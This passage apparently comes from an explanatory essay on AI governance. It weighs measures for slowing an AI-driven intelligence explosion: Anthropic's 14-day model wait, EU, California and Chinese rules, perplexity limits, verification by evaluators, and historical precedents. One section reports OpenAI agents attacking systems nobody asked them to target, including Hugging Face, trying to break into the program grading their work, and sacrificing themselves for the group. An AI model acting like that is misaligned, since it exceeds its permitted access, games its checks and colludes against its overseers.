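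A trigger based on measured speed could come too late. In the earlier example of steps lasting 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the whole series has about five months left when progress reaches five times its starting speed. Confirming the speed-up for several months would use up most of that time. A real explosion would probably be less abrupt, but the faster it was, the less useful this trigger would be.

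Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026. According to TIME, the company dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It now promised a delay only if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In late November, Anthropic added a measure that applies directly to the feedback loop. After training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its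 next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate and considers a case in which self-improvement runs for six more generations of models. Six waits total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster, waiting two weeks to use it delays progress by a little over two days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is seven days.

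A waiting period matters more as generations get shorter. If each generation has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows only four to six. The longer wait could end acceleration, like the three-month minimum in the earlier table. But a company could try to make each generation a larger improvement, and older models could do more of the research.

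The wording of Anthropic's promise also leaves a gap. If the company cut the compute needed to run an existing model by a factor of ten without making it more capable, the wait might not apply, because the new version would not advance the frontier of capabilities. Yet the same chips could then run ten times as many AI researchers. The six-week delay to pretraining has a similar weakness, because researchers can keep improving their algorithms during the delay and use the improvements in the pretraining run that follows.

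### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, identified mainly by a threshold of 10^25 training operations, must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research and never offers in Europe appears to fall outside most of these duties.

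Compute thresholds also become less useful as software improves. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. In a software explosion, the same drop could happen within months.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers' internal use of AI models. Large developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including risks from models that evade oversight. They also have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law gives officials some warning of an intelligence explosion but doesn't limit how fast a company can use AI to improve AI.

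The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Its controls could cover internal research if evaluators were free to examine it, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary.

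China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could extend to training and internal use.

The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit China to any policy, and China may want controls that leave its own developers free to catch up. Even so, the essay makes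 it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously.

### Proposals for limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and wider limits on the pace of AI. The limits on self-improvement are the most directly relevant to a software explosion.

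Heads of leading companies rarely ask for such a law, and not everyone trusts Amodei's request. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A law would partly answer Karpf's objection, although a leading company would still gain from rules that preserved its lead.

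A speed limit needs a measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. Pretraining lowers perplexity, and Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from lowering it further. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI better.

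Perplexity measures the result of training, so it would reflect progress from better algorithms as well as from more chips. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two equally good models both have a log-perplexity of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their log-perplexities per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A rule against going below 0.7 would stop only the second. Companies could avoid this by measuring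 perplexity per character on the same text.

A limit on perplexity would also leave two kinds of progress unrestricted. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model a much better researcher without lowering its perplexity. A company could also keep making a permitted model cheaper to run, so the feedback loop could still increase the number of AI researchers. The limit would restrain one source of capability, but it would have to be combined with other limits, as Pachocki himself suggests.

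### Calls for a pause

Critics of these plans want development to stop. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Häggström compares slowing down to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, which he argues is still dangerous if nobody knows where the edge is.

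In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that first set out his plan, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

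Pachocki takes a similar position. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He also signed an open letter in July asking the American government to pace AI development. Support for a slowdown now includes senior figures at two leading companies, but neither company has stopped its research.

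Public opinion would allow governments to do more than they have. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results, and conclude that people may be willing to give up some capability to reduce risk if serious harm occurs. But people who support rules may not support stopping research, and they may change their minds if a pause delays products they want. In another survey Genewein and colleagues cite, AI researchers disagree widely about the best pace, although a significant share want more caution.

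### The argument from competition

The main reason to doubt that anyone will slow down is competition. Genewein and colleagues draw on a 2015 paper by Allan Dafoe, one of their number, which describes a process called "military–economic adaptationism". States and other groups that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. Applied to a software explosion, the argument has four premises:

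1. Companies and countries compete for wealth and military power.
2. AI that improves itself would give whoever has it a large advantage.
3. Anyone who slows down alone will therefore fall behind rivals who don't.
4. Rivals cannot reliably agree to slow down together, because each would suspect the others of cheating.

If all four are true, pressure to slow down will usually fail. The first is clearly true, and the second is likely if an explosion is possible. But the advantage is worth having only if the winner can control the AI. Two governments that both expect an uncontrolled explosion to destroy them share an interest in preventing it, but they need to trust each other to act on it. The Qiushi essay therefore matters more than its lack of legal force suggests.

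Dafoe's process also works slowly. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990 and came to no harm, because no rival could exploit the decision. A country that shows restraint may not lose out to its competitors for decades, whereas a useful slowdown in AI research might last a year. Leaders' fear of falling behind is more likely to defeat such a slowdown, and that fear can be strong even when the actual danger is small.

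#### How many have to agree?

Companies can coordinate more easily when fewer of them are able to start an intelligence explosion. The accord needed only six signatures, including one from Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the other signatories. Karpf writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. China's best openly available models are some months behind the leading models.

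Genewein and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive development to others. The risk is serious for companies that need only talented people and a modest number of chips. A software explosion, however, needs an enormous stock of chips. A few American companies own most of them, and nobody can quickly move a gigawatt data centre abroad. But if software became thousands of times more efficient, far smaller developers could eventually set off an explosion themselves, so limiting today's leaders would not prevent one indefinitely.

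Agreements between companies also face a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from limiting production together. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

Competition can also spread caution. Amodei says he told new employees to let the companies they had turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did, he says, those companies became more interested in the same practices. After Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. Hosting evaluators also demands much less of a company than stopping research for a year, so competition can spread less demanding precautions even if it doesn't spread a slowdown.

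#### Can the leader afford to wait?

A company with a six-month lead can pause for six months before its rival catches up, if the rival progresses as fast as the leader did. During an explosion, the same lead in time means a growing lead in ability. Suppose the leader's successive doublings of software efficiency take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and a rival follows the same path exactly six months behind. When the leader completes its second doubling, the rival has completed one, but when the leader completes its fourth, the rival is only three-quarters of the way through its second.

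The leader could therefore be far ahead and still have only six months to spend on safety. It would also need to know how large its lead is. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly all insiders agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents. Yet by September, OpenAI had a model that could prove a famous result about fluid flow. Because so many of the strongest models are unreleased, a company can easily misjudge its position. A rival can also close the gap much sooner if it steals the leader's model or learns of its key ideas.

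In its February policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it was in the lead. If that condition still applies, a close race would weaken the promise when competition makes caution most valuable.

### Checking on rivals

An agreement to slow down is easier to keep when each side can see what the other is doing. Satellites can find new data centres, and export records can show where chips went, but neither would reveal a software-driven intelligence explosion. From outside, a data centre running AI systems that do research can look the same as one serving customers.

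Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see internal results, talk to staff and check whether a company was keeping its promises during training.

Even with internal data from Anthropic, METR could only place the company's speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A law that limited a company to twice its earlier pace would be almost impossible to enforce with measurements this imprecise. A waiting period would be much easier to check, because evaluators could use computer logs to see which model carried out a research task and when. A company could still hide work on machines that evaluators did not know about, but it would need many chips, and many employees would have to keep the secret.

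None of this solves the problem between countries, because the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's evaluators read their most valuable research. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could build some trust, but it cannot show what either country is training. An intelligence explosion would need a large share of existing chips, so inspectors could in principle look for one by checking how data centres use their chips. They would first need a way to do this without exposing commercial or military secrets.

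### Earlier cases of restraint

Genewein and colleagues call centralised global regulation historically rare and think it may be unrealistic for AI. Restraint has nevertheless worked in some fields for a time:

| Technology | Restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments | Researchers largely complied, and resumed under safety rules within about two years |
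| Nuclear tests | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the others followed |
| Nuclear tests | A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water | The three countries moved their tests underground |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large programme |

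The biologists' pause is the most encouraging precedent for a pause by AI companies. It was short, covered specific experiments and ended when scientists had agreed on precautions. It also involved much less money. AI developers have huge spending commitments, and much of the income that funds those commitments comes from their leading models.

The nuclear test ban is a closer parallel for an agreement between rival governments. Countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but could not always tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union and the West could not agree on inspections. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore banned atmospheric tests, which the parties could verify, but allowed underground ones. An AI agreement that followed the same pattern would restrict new data centres and public releases, but not the internal research that matters for a software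 explosion.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on promises without verification. Software research is at least as easy to hide as a bioweapons laboratory, although the computers it needs take up much more space.

### What accidents have changed

Genewein and colleagues think a large, visible accident could make further progress towards superintelligence politically or commercially impossible, even if it remained technically feasible. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and the last shut down in 2023. China paused approvals for new reactors, then resumed construction.

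In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident was a serious warning. Amodei considers it one of two reasons to slow down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

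Organisations often contribute to such failures. Genewein and colleagues cite research that often traces accidents in complex systems to managers' decisions instead of isolated technical faults. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The response has mostly been new rules. Anthropic invited evaluators in, the companies signed the accord, and OpenAI adopted new release requirements. The clearest slowdowns are Anthropic's 14-day wait and its six-week delay to one training run, and both came months after the incident. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic in October was still about twice as fast as before.

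Research might have been even faster without the incident, and a six-week delay announced in November would not yet show up in measurements of progress. But so far accidents have changed how companies supervise AI much more than how quickly they improve it. A more destructive accident could have a different effect, especially if it harmed people who could vote or sue. Even then, governments might restrict only public access, as they would if they blamed misuse, and internal research would continue.

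An intelligence explosion could leave little time for this kind of learning. If lawmakers need a year to respond to an accident, and a year's worth of research takes a month, AI may have changed completely by the time the new rules apply.

### The costs of slowing down

A slowdown would delay benefits as well as dangers. Genewein and colleagues mention advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, and note that some people think losing these could destabilise societies. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean about a million more deaths, unless it also prevented a disaster that would have killed more people.

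Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Trustworthy AI could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. If careful developers stopped while reckless ones continued, the world might have fewer defences when it needed them. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is also limited, because a model that its developer cannot control is of little use as a defence.

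A badly designed pause, like a limit on the current paradigm, could make a later explosion faster. If companies stopped research for a year but kept installing chips at the current rate, they would resume with 2.6 times as many AI researchers and 2.6 times as much compute for experiments. Limits on construction would prevent this, but they would also reduce the income and computing power available for everything else.

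Much therefore depends on what researchers do with the extra time. Anthropic's 14-day wait lets them use a new model for safety research, which may be long enough to find an obvious fault. They would need much longer to invent a reliable way of monitoring models that hide their reasoning, so Pachocki wants each limit to end when a specific safety goal is met, not on a set date. Companies would then have a strong incentive to do the safety work, but also to declare it finished too early.
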